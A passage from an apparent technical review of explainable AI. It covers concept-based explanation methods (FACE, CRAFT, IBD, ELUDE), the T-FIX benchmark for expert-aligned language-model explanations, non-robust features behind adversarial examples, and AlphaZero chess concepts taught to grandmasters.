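FACE was also better at restoring accuracy when the most important concepts were added back to a blank embedding. The deletion scores are stronger evidence than its lower KL, because FACE minimises KL. On ImageNet and COCO, faithfulness rose with a penalty weight λ of 0.00001 but fell sharply once λ reached about 1,000.

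Bhusal and colleagues also prove that the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to at most √(2 × KL). For the average KL on ImageNet, this limit is 0.66, so one category's probability could still change by up to 33 percentage points. On CelebA, it could change by up to about 10 points.

FACE's concepts were sometimes less intuitive than CRAFT's. For photographs of rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept was the head, while FACE's was the fur on the body. For "gray hair", CRAFT picked out hair, and FACE picked out parts of the face. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features, but the method doesn't support that conclusion. Both parts of FACE's objective depend only on the product UWᵀ, which can often be divided into concepts in more than one way. The penalty therefore helps the concepts jointly preserve the prediction, but it doesn't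 establish that the network uses each one. Recolouring the hair in the photographs and rerunning the network would test this more directly.

Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people understand FACE's concepts or compare the concepts with expert annotations. They acknowledge that the penalty's effect on understandability is unknown. CRAFT's scores of 0.028 for expert alignment and 0.752 for deletion come from different pictures, so they can't be used together to estimate the trade-off.

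### Scoring explanations written in words

Language models usually explain their answers in sentences, which can't be compared with an outline pixel by pixel. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to such explanations. It dropped the chest X-rays and added two medical tasks: predicting cardiac arrest from heart recordings, and predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from hospital records.

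Each task has a list of criteria that specialists use. One sepsis criterion is that the condition is more likely to progress quickly and cause death in people over 65. OpenAI's o3 deep research tool drafted the lists from published literature, and ten experts corrected them. The experts left about 90 per cent of the criteria unchanged. The drafts may have been good, but people who start from a plausible draft may also overlook what it omits.

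A language model, GPT-5-mini, scores each explanation in four steps:

1. It splits the explanation into single claims and merges repetitions.
2. It rejects claims that have no basis in the input or don't help explain the prediction. About 77 per cent survive.
3. It gathers the claims related to each criterion and rates each group as a complete match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0).
4. It gives each claim the highest rating of any group it belongs to. Rejected and unrelated claims get zero, and the final score is the average over all claims.

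Suppose an explanation of a high sepsis risk mentions a fever, a fast heart rate, the patient's age of 37 and visible distress, but the record doesn't mention distress. If the fever and heart rate claims fully match a criterion about vital signs and the other two claims score 0, the explanation scores 2/4, or 0.5. Leaving out the age and distress would raise its score to 1. FIXScore penalises a method for leaving parts of the input uncovered, but T-FIX has no penalty for omitting important criteria, so an explanation consisting of one fully matching claim can score 1.

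Havaldar and colleagues scored six models that were available in January 2026, on 100 examples per task. These are the results when the prompt simply asked for an answer and an explanation:

| Model | Matter maps | Supernovae | Politeness | Emotion | Gallbladder | Cardiac arrest | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
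| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

No model was best at everything, and medicine was the hardest field. More elaborate prompts didn't help overall. Averaged over all models and tasks, the plain prompt scored 0.71, asking for step-by-step reasoning scored 0.70, breaking the task into smaller questions scored 0.65, and having the model question its own uncertainties scored 0.63. The last score may be low partly because statements of doubt count as claims but probably match few criteria.

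How well an explanation matched the experts' criteria had little to do with whether the prediction was correct. With the plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.5's explanations of astronomical objects scored 0.78 for alignment, but it identified only 8 per cent of the objects correctly, about the same as guessing among the 14 types. Havaldar and colleagues also compared alignment and accuracy across the examples within each task and found mostly weak or statistically insignificant correlations. Their tests had an 86 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 but only a 52 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.20, so they could have missed a weak correlation.

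The automatic scores seem reasonable but imprecise. Trained annotators, who also co-wrote the paper, judged 92 per cent of the alignment ratings accurate across 35 explanations. Agreement between annotators was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Specialists also found some ratings too generous. For example, GPT-5-mini gave the top score to the claim that fading at all wavelengths supports a "Type Ia supernova", but the astrophysicists pointed out that many short-lived objects fade this way. Using GPT-5-mini to score its own explanations is another concern, though two other scoring models mostly ranked the same models near the top and bottom.

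### Expert reasons that the model may not have used

Even an accurate expert alignment score does not measure faithfulness. Like T-EBAnO's survey, T-FIX can show that the stated reasons are good ones, but not that they produced the prediction. Suppose a model predicts sepsis whenever a patient's record shows that a doctor ordered a particular blood test, but explains the prediction by the patient's fever and heart rate. This explanation could get a perfect score on T-FIX. A faithful explanation that cited the test order would score lower, although it would be far more useful to a hospital deciding whether to rely on the model.

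Several medical studies from 2026 examine whether explanations are faithful to the model. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) describes a test that deletes the text for a concept the model cited and checks whether the model's answer changes. It concludes that accuracy, consistency and consensus are all misleading guides to faithfulness. Together with the T-FIX results, this means that a correct answer is poor evidence that the explanation is faithful or that it matches expert reasoning.

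*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) comes closer to measuring both properties. It combines deleting the model's stated reasons with human ratings of answers to real patients' questions. Clinicians rated faithfulness and safety, while laypeople rated trustworthiness and ease of understanding. However, the clinicians could only judge whether the reasoning looked sound, so only the deletions actually test faithfulness.

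*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of scoring schemes for medical reasoning, identifies faithfulness as the clearest gap. Medicine has faithfulness tests, but the review found none that combines a rubric with free-text reasoning about a patient's history over time. It recommends testing faithfulness in a companion experiment that changes the input.

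Splitting explanations into claims would make that experiment easier. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) already uses such a split to test faithfulness, and T-FIX uses one to score expert alignment. A researcher could therefore score each claim twice. For the claim about fever, the first score would record whether it matches a sepsis criterion, and the second whether the predicted risk falls when the temperature in the record is changed to normal. The risk might stay high even if the model uses fever, because a fast heart rate might be enough to keep it high. Changing the two signs separately and then together would help distinguish this case from one in which the model did not use fever at all.

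## Features for which people have no concept: image patterns and chess ideas

A researcher can test whether a model uses fever because fever has a name and an entry in the patient's record. Networks also learn features that nobody has named, and people's ability to grasp them varies. In one experiment, the features were patterns too faint for people to see in photographs. In another, they were chess plans that surprised four of the world's best players, who then partly learned them.

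### Patterns that predict but cannot be seen

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. For example, a network may classify an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, even though the photograph looks unchanged to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations often change something that really does predict the label, whereas many researchers had regarded such errors as a malfunction.

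Their definitions cover two categories, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst alteration δ from a permitted set Δ:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

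The set Δ might allow every pixel to change by up to 4 brightness steps out of 255. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but its correlation with the label becomes negative under the worst changes Δ allows.

Suppose every cat photograph contains a faint checkerboard that raises or lowers each pixel by one brightness step, and every dog photograph contains the reverse pattern. A feature that measures this pattern, scaled to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, predicts the label perfectly, but an attacker who can change each pixel by four steps can push a cat's value from +1 to −3. If the feature instead measured a visible marking that differs by 50 steps in each direction, the same attack would lower its value only from +1 to +0.92. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it doesn't favor the marking over the checkerboard.

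The definitions don't mention people, but they relate to human perception through the choice of Δ. Researchers usually choose Δ to include only alterations that people don't notice, so people are also unlikely to notice a pattern that such alterations can reverse.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether real photographs contain useful patterns of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could predict the label:

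1. They trained an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. They assigned each photograph a new label, such as "frog" for a dog.
3. They altered the photograph slightly until the network classified it as a frog.
4. They stored the altered photograph with the label "frog".
5. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The table shows the new networks' percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories, and on a version of ImageNet with a few broad categories.

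| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with one fixed new label per category | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the random labels, visible features might explain some of the accuracy, because altering an image of a dog might add a trace of a frog's visible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that found such traces could account for a small amount of the accuracy.

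The fixed labels rule out visible features as the source of the new network's accuracy. If every dog in the training set has the label "frog", a network that learns from visible features will call real dogs frogs and get nearly every test photograph wrong. The new network got 43.7 per cent right, so it must have learned a good deal from the faint patterns, even though the visible features also predicted its training labels.

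*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five public datasets of small medical images and found the same effect. A radiologist would have seen only labelling mistakes in the training images, but networks trained on them reached 59 per cent accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11 per cent, and 82 per cent on a pneumonia task, where guessing gives 50.

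### What a readable explanation leaves out

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such a network cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful. Two photographs, an original and its altered copy, are enough to show this. They have the same visible features, so an explanation that uses only those features must be the same for both, but the network's outputs differ. An explanation therefore omits whatever changed the output unless it includes an unnamed part. The same problem arose in Latent SHAP, where two inputs shared all their attributes but received different scores.

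The argument shows that something is missing, but not how much. The 63.3 per cent in the table measures how well the faint patterns predict on their own, and an ordinary network may rely on them less than this figure suggests. On unaltered photographs, the visible and invisible features usually predict the same label. A surrogate that used only visible features could therefore have high fidelity on ordinary photographs and fail completely on altered ones. Mouton and colleagues' ordinary networks classified at most 0.04 per cent of images correctly under attack.

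Highlighting image regions doesn't avoid the problem, because when the highlighted region is a kidney, the network may have used a faint texture there instead of the kidney's shape.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things that people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, "nose" would be a rough name for the feature rather than a false one, and readable explanations would leave out less.

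### Useful for one kind of training

Faint patterns may predict an image's label but carry little information about what is in the picture. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a network can learn to classify images by a meaningless mark added to them. They propose that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways.

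Researchers made one set of images with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones. They then trained networks on each set with four methods. One method was ordinary training with labels, and the other three used no labels. Of these three, one trained the network to match different versions of the same image, another to fill in hidden patches, and the third to remove added noise. Finally, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to each network's embeddings and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original images.

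On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 0.79 of the original accuracy under every training method, while non-robust features fell as low as 0.31. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 categories, non-robust features kept 0.65 when the network learned from labels but only 0.14 when it learned by removing noise, while robust features kept 0.88 and 0.86 respectively. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning they work only for the kind of training that produced them.

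This is a good objection to treating the patterns as knowledge about dogs and frogs, but a much weaker defense of readable explanations. The snow behind the wolves was also a shortcut, and an explanation of that classifier still had to mention it. If a network trained with labels relies on a faint pattern, a faithful explanation has to account for that pattern, even if it would not be useful to a differently trained network.

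### Training a network to ignore faint patterns

Another response is to change the network. Robust training, also called adversarial training, replaces the usual error on each image with the error after the worst permitted alteration:

minimise E[max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y)]

where L is the network's error. A feature that the attacker can reverse now increases the error, so the network learns to rely on others. Mouton and colleagues used a variant that balances accuracy on ordinary images against stability under attack. These are their results for two of the five datasets, in per cent:

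| Images | Training | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.55 | 24.89 |
| Tissue slides | Robust | 76.08 | 45.78 |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.90 | 27.72 |
| Retinal scans | Robust | 72.60 | 60.90 |

The corruptions included blur, noise and changes in contrast. Robust training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 points across the five datasets, and improved accuracy on corrupted images for all but the pneumonia task. The gains might shrink if the ordinary networks were also trained on blurred and noisy images, which Mouton and colleagues did not try.

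The robust networks' explanations also looked better. In Mouton and colleagues' example, the robust network's map of the pixels that most affected the score concentrated on anatomy relevant to the kidney and hardly changed under attack, while the ordinary network's map looked almost like noise. Ilyas and colleagues explain this mathematically for a simple case with two bell-shaped clouds of data. Robust training can turn the direction in which the classifier is most sensitive towards the line joining the clouds' centres. Moving an image in that direction makes it look more like a typical member of the other category.

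Robust training produces a different network, so it doesn't explain the original one any better. A hospital that used the robust network would get explanations of the network it was using, which a smoothed pixel map does not provide, but its predictions would be less accurate. This replaces the conflict between faithfulness and understandability with the older one between accuracy and interpretability. The loss of accuracy is avoidable in principle, since Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial dataset on which robust training finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier.

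Robustness also does not guarantee that people will understand or approve of a feature. Snow is easy to see and hard to remove with tiny changes to an image, so robust training alone would not stop a network from using it to recognise wolves.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist, and the answer affects how much a readable explanation must leave out. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute these examples to superposition, in which a network can represent more features than its embedding has numbers by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Activating one feature then slightly activates the features that overlap with it. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make these small effects add up. If 100 features each overlap with "frog" by 0.05, activating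 each by 0.2 raises "frog" by 100 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.

In small artificial networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 numbers, more superposition made the network easier to attack, and robust training reduced superposition. The evidence from ResNet18, a real image network, is less direct because Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition there. As a proxy, they used the error of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits embeddings into many separate features, and found that it was lower for networks trained against stronger attacks.

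On this account, the faint pattern that makes a network label a dog as a frog could slightly change many features at once, some of which people might already have names for, rather than being a feature for which they have no concept. Gorton and Lewis similarly explain the mislabelled training set as pictures that carry traces of many useful features. A readable explanation of an altered picture might then be possible in principle, but it would have to list a great many tiny effects.

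The two accounts may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of artificial network with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. After robust training, the network had dropped the 70 weak features and no others at all four levels of sparsity tested. At two of those levels, an ordinary network kept all 100. Elimadi concludes that robust training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. But the experiment's design made the loss of the weak features very likely. By a rough calculation, the permitted attack was at least four times as large as the highest value a weak feature could take, and losing such a feature hardly affected the network's error.

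Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that there are two kinds of adversarial example. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and checked whether an altered image also changed the copies' output. An alteration that did had probably changed a predictive pattern in the data, while one that didn't had exploited a quirk of one network, which they call an "adversarial bug".

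Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images slightly, as in the network's training. After these changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95 per cent of the time, whereas images designed to fool only one network went back to their correct label 86 per cent of the time. Many of the successful weak attacks exploited bugs, while stronger attacks mostly changed predictive patterns. Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment with mislabelled data and again found that networks learned from such data.

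The central result of 2019 has therefore held up, although an adversarial example is no longer proof of a non-robust feature. A second result from the same work has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues made a "robust" training set by rebuilding images from a robust network's embeddings, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. Li and colleagues found little robustness when they used a stronger attack. In Crawford and colleagues' test, accuracy under attack was 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent with robust training, and they found that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features. So far, filtering the images has not been an adequate substitute for changing how the network learns.

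### Looking for ideas that only AlphaZero has

A player can see everything in a chess position, so if they fail to understand a program's move, the difficulty is knowing what matters about the position. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its network.

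Human concepts may match a network's features less well in the layers closest to its decision. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper layers. The deeper layers may simply have discarded information that was no longer needed, so the drop doesn't show that they contain ideas unknown to people.

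In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas directly. They first ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the embeddings from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for those from human games. The difference is modest, but it suggested where to look for ideas that people lack.

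AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues used positions on which two late versions of the program disagreed, and compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with weaker ones it had considered. For each concept they looked for a direction v in the network's embeddings that satisfied

minimise ‖v‖₁, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

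where z⁺ₜ is the embedding after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a weaker one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, keeps most of them at zero. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as printed, so the program presumably also requires some minimum difference.

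The direction v separates preferred continuations from rejected ones, but this doesn't prove that v caused AlphaZero's preference. Changing the embedding along v and checking whether the chosen move changed would test faithfulness more directly.

### Filtering for teachable and new ideas

Many of these directions would represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities and called these the concept's prototypes. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 per cent of the prototypes, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest.

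For comparison, the same student also trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but it improved much less than with the prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters. "New" here means poorly represented in the grandmasters' recorded games, and a player might know an idea but rarely get the chance to use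 it.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

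| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Every player improved, and the overall success rate rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If each of the ten changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, there would be eight or more gains about 5 per cent of the time.

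Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. The results were eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. The standard error must therefore be at least 0.3, which puts the average gain less than three standard errors above zero. They call the study a proof of concept because it had so few participants.

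A bigger weakness is that the paper describes no control group for the grandmasters, although the AI student had a control condition with random positions. The grandmasters may have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong and that they should look for something strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think that players of this standard already look for unusual ideas. A second group could study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then take the same final test. The AI student improved with random positions, which is a reason to expect that this group would improve somewhat too. The puzzles were allocated at random, so a systematic difference in difficulty is unlikely, but with four puzzles per concept there could still be a difference by chance.

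The puzzles suggest a more specific idea than a tendency to play odd moves. In one, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and only then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work, and without it White would have been lost. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

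Grandmasters already knew each part of the plan, such as provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised them, as did the positions in which AlphaZero used it. Schut and colleagues could describe the concept only loosely, as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces. They acknowledge it isn't clear exactly what the examples of the concept have in common.

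The grandmasters therefore learned at most part of what understandability requires. They could apply some of the concepts to new positions, but the study did not ask them to identify any, and the researchers could not name the concepts precisely.

### Why one kind of feature was easier to learn

People lack concepts for the image patterns and the chess ideas for different reasons. They cannot see a change of a few brightness steps spread over a whole photograph. When Li and colleagues generated images of non-robust features from random noise, the results still looked like noise. AlphaZero's plans, by contrast, are sequences of legal moves, which a player can replay, vary and discuss. A grandmaster can also connect them with hundreds of related ideas. A beginner doesn't have those ideas and would probably learn very little from the same puzzles.

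The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the grandmasters saw only ideas that had passed a filter for teachability, which removed nearly all the candidates. Neither Ilyas and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tried to teach people to recognise non-robust features. Software could amplify a faint pattern until it was visible, and a patient observer might learn to tell the patterns apart. The observer might then predict the network's answers without knowing why the pattern is associated with frogs.

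How well people can understand a feature therefore depends on their training as well as on the feature, and can change within a few hours of study. A survey that asks people to rate features at first sight would miss this and count AlphaZero's concepts as failures, because one grandmaster solved none of the puzzles before studying them.

### Inventing words for a model's concepts

A feature that people can partly learn but not describe may need a new name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and that forcing a machine's concepts into existing words will distort them. They propose coining neologisms for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. A good neologism should be general enough to use in many situations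 and specific enough to convey something precise.

In their demonstrations, a new word for length let them control how long a language model's answers were, and another new word made its answers more varied. Each such word is a new embedding added to the model's vocabulary. Training adjusts only this embedding until the word produces the intended behaviour.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) took the idea further by asking models what their new words meant. The researchers trained one word to make a model give incorrect answers, starting from the embedding of the ordinary word "single". They then asked the model questions such as what kinds of response the word describes, and had another model, Gemini, summarise the replies. The summary correctly gave the word's meaning as incorrect answers. In another experiment, the researchers combined new words for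 short answers, answers containing numbers and answers to which the model assigned a high probability. This controlled the combinations better than giving the model a few examples did.

Most of these words stand for things that people could already describe. The researchers knew what "wrong answers" meant before they trained the word, so they could check the model's description. They could not check the description of a concept that people lack in the same way, and a fluent description might be plausible without being faithful.

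A harder test would start from a direction found inside a network such as AlphaZero. Researchers could coin a word for it and use examples to teach the word to one group of chess players, while a second group studied the same examples without the word. If the first group predicted AlphaZero's moves in new positions more accurately, the word would have helped more than the examples alone. For a faint image pattern, a word alone would not help, because a reader who cannot see the pattern cannot tell when the word applies.

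## Explaining a model with named attributes plus a small unnamed remainder

An explanation can measure how much a feature contributes without naming it. For an image classifier, this means measuring how much of a prediction familiar attributes such as "bed" and "sky" account for, and how much is left over.

### A residual for every prediction

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, did this for networks whose last layer computes each category's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. The weights for one category, such as "living room", form a list w. Their method, IBD, rewrites that list in terms of concepts:

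w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

Each q is a direction in the embedding that detects one concept, such as "sofa", and r is the residual. Zhou and colleagues found the directions by training a small classifier for each of 660 objects and parts, using images with labelled outlines. The program adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that most reduces r. It allows only positive weights s, because "has a sofa" is easier to understand than "lacks a sofa".

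Applying both sides to the embedding of one photograph splits its score in the same way. For a photograph that a network labelled "topiary garden", "hedge" contributed 21.0 per cent, "palm" 7.6, "tail" 6.6, "brush" 5.7, "sculpture" 5.2, "sheep" 4.5 and "flower" 3.4. The residual made up the other 46.0 per cent. For a photograph of a living room, the residual was 40.2 per cent.

Both examples are better than typical. For a ResNet50 network that classifies scenes, the residual averaged 65.9 per cent. (The later ELUDE paper misquotes this figure as the share that IBD explains.) Zhou and colleagues add that even a very large list of concepts might not eliminate the residual, because a network may use visual features that match no natural human concept.

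### What ELUDE changes

*ELUDE* (Explanation via Labelled and Unlabelled DEcomposition; Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) changes both parts of the sum. The named part uses human labels directly, as a list of ones and zeros recording which attributes annotators marked in the picture. The attributes' weights can be negative, so "sky" can count against "bedroom". IBD leaves a separate full-length residual for every category, whereas ELUDE condenses the remainder into a few directions that all categories share. ELUDE is also designed to reproduce only the predicted category, while IBD accounts for the whole score.

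Write a(x) for the attributes of image x, and f(x) for its embedding just before the network's last layer. ELUDE gives every category a score:

scores = W a(x) + V U f(x)

W holds the attribute weights. U condenses the embedding to r numbers, and V turns those into a contribution to each category. The number r is called the rank. Training has two stages:

1. minimise Σ CE(ŷ, W a(x)) + λ‖W‖₁
2. minimise Σ CE(ŷ, W a(x) + V U f(x)), keeping W fixed and r small

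Here ŷ is the category the network predicted, and CE (cross-entropy) is large when the explanation gives that category a low probability. The term λ‖W‖₁ penalises the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero and keeps the explanation short.

The attributes are trained first because the network's last layer already computes the scores from f(x). If both parts were trained together, the second could copy that layer and leave nothing for the attributes to explain. Limiting the second part's rank makes copying harder, but only training the attributes first ensures that they account for as much as they can.

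To choose the rank, Ramaswamy and colleagues find the smallest rank at which the embedding alone imitates the network, then subtract the number of attributes in use. For a network that sorts scenes into 16 groups, this rule gave a rank of 32 − 29 = 3, but the explanation needed a rank of 8. They suggest this is because the 29 attributes don't cover all 16 groups. The rule also assumes that each attribute replaces one dimension, which need not be true. The 32 is odd too, because a linear map that outputs 16 scores never needs more than 16 numbers from the embedding. The extra dimensions can only have made the fitting easier.

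### How much the attributes reproduce

The scene networks were versions of ResNet18 trained on the Places365 image dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted the explanations on 11,839 images from another dataset, ADE20k, and tested them on 3,947 more. For the two simpler networks, they used the 112 objects and parts that appeared in at least 150 of the fitting images. They also explained two classifiers of 200 bird species, one of them a concept bottleneck model, which has a layer trained to predict named attributes. The table shows the percentage of each network's predictions that the explanation reproduced.

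| Network | Attributes alone | Attributes and remainder | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 95.7 | – | 97.7 |
| 16 scene groups | 46.2 | over 70 (rank 4), over 75 (rank 8) | 78.0 |
| 365 scenes | – | over 65 (rank 32), over 70 (rank 64) | – |
| Birds, concept bottleneck | 29.4 | over 80 (rank 8) | – |
| Birds, ordinary ResNet18 | 26.6 | over 80 (rank 32) | – |

The introduction to *ELUDE* gives 16 dimensions for the bottleneck model, but the experiments reached 80 per cent with eight.

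The ceiling is the score of a linear model that Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted to the full embedding on the same ADE20k images. It measures how well the network's last layer can be relearned from a limited number of images, drawn from a collection the network didn't train on. A linear model could in principle score higher, because the network's own last layer is linear and would reproduce every prediction. Because of this ceiling, when ELUDE "completes" the explanation of the 16-group network, it accounts for close to 78 per cent of the predictions and leaves nearly a quarter unexplained.

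Eight dimensions is also a smaller reduction than it seems, because the last layer of a 16-group network uses at most 16. The compression is more impressive for the 365 scenes, where 64 dimensions reproduced over 70 per cent of the predictions, although the last layer could use several hundred.

The combined score is a poor measure of what the attributes contribute. The embedding alone can reach the maximum score, so at a high enough rank ELUDE would reach it even if the attributes were random ones and zeros. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* proposes a sanity check for such cases, in which explanations that use random concepts should score lower. For ELUDE, a fair check would compare real and random attributes at the same rank, and the difference in score would show how much the real attributes contribute.

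### What a low score can mean

The 46.2 per cent for attributes alone is an average, and the results varied widely between scene groups. The table shows, for each group, the percentage of the network's predictions of that group that the attributes reproduced.

| Scene group | Reproduced |
|---|---|
| Home or hotel | 99.0 |
| Commercial buildings and towns | 93.5 |
| Water, ice and snow | 60.6 |
| Forest, field and jungle | 40.2 |
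| Workplace | 14.2 |
| Shopping and dining | 12.4 |
| Three other groups | 3.2 to 6.5 |
| Seven other groups | 0.0 |

One of the last seven groups is mountains, deserts and sky. The explanation never assigns an image to this group when the network does, even though "mountain" is among the attributes and has one of the largest weights for the group. We therefore can't conclude that the network recognises these seven groups by features people don't have words for.

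Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that ADE20k contains more images of some groups than others, and that it has many images of homes and hotels. The penalty on weights worsens the effect of this imbalance, because getting a group with few images right reduces the total error only slightly, which may be less than the larger weights add to the penalty. The high frequency of homes and hotels also inflates the best result, since an explanation that always answered "home or hotel" would score 100 per cent on that group.

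The same pattern appears with 365 scenes. Of the 121 scenes that the network predicted more than 25 times, the attributes alone never predicted 46, including "arcade" and "berth". They reproduced more than 80 per cent of the predictions for eight scenes, among them "bedroom", "kitchen" and "street". People know what an arcade is, so the problem may be that the list lacks labels for the things that distinguish one.

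The form of the explanation can also leave combinations of named attributes in the remainder. Suppose a network that chooses between "hotel" and "home" picks "hotel" when it detects both a bed and a desk, or neither, and "home" when it detects only one. In a weighted sum, a bed adds the same amount whether or not there is a desk, so it can't count towards "hotel" in one case and against it in the other. The second stage will look for the missing pattern in the embedding, and the remainder would then be something we could name, "both or neither".

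Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define the remainder in a way that avoids this problem. Their "model completeness error" is the error of the best possible prediction of the network's output f from the concepts C:

MCE = inf over η of RMSE(f, η(C))

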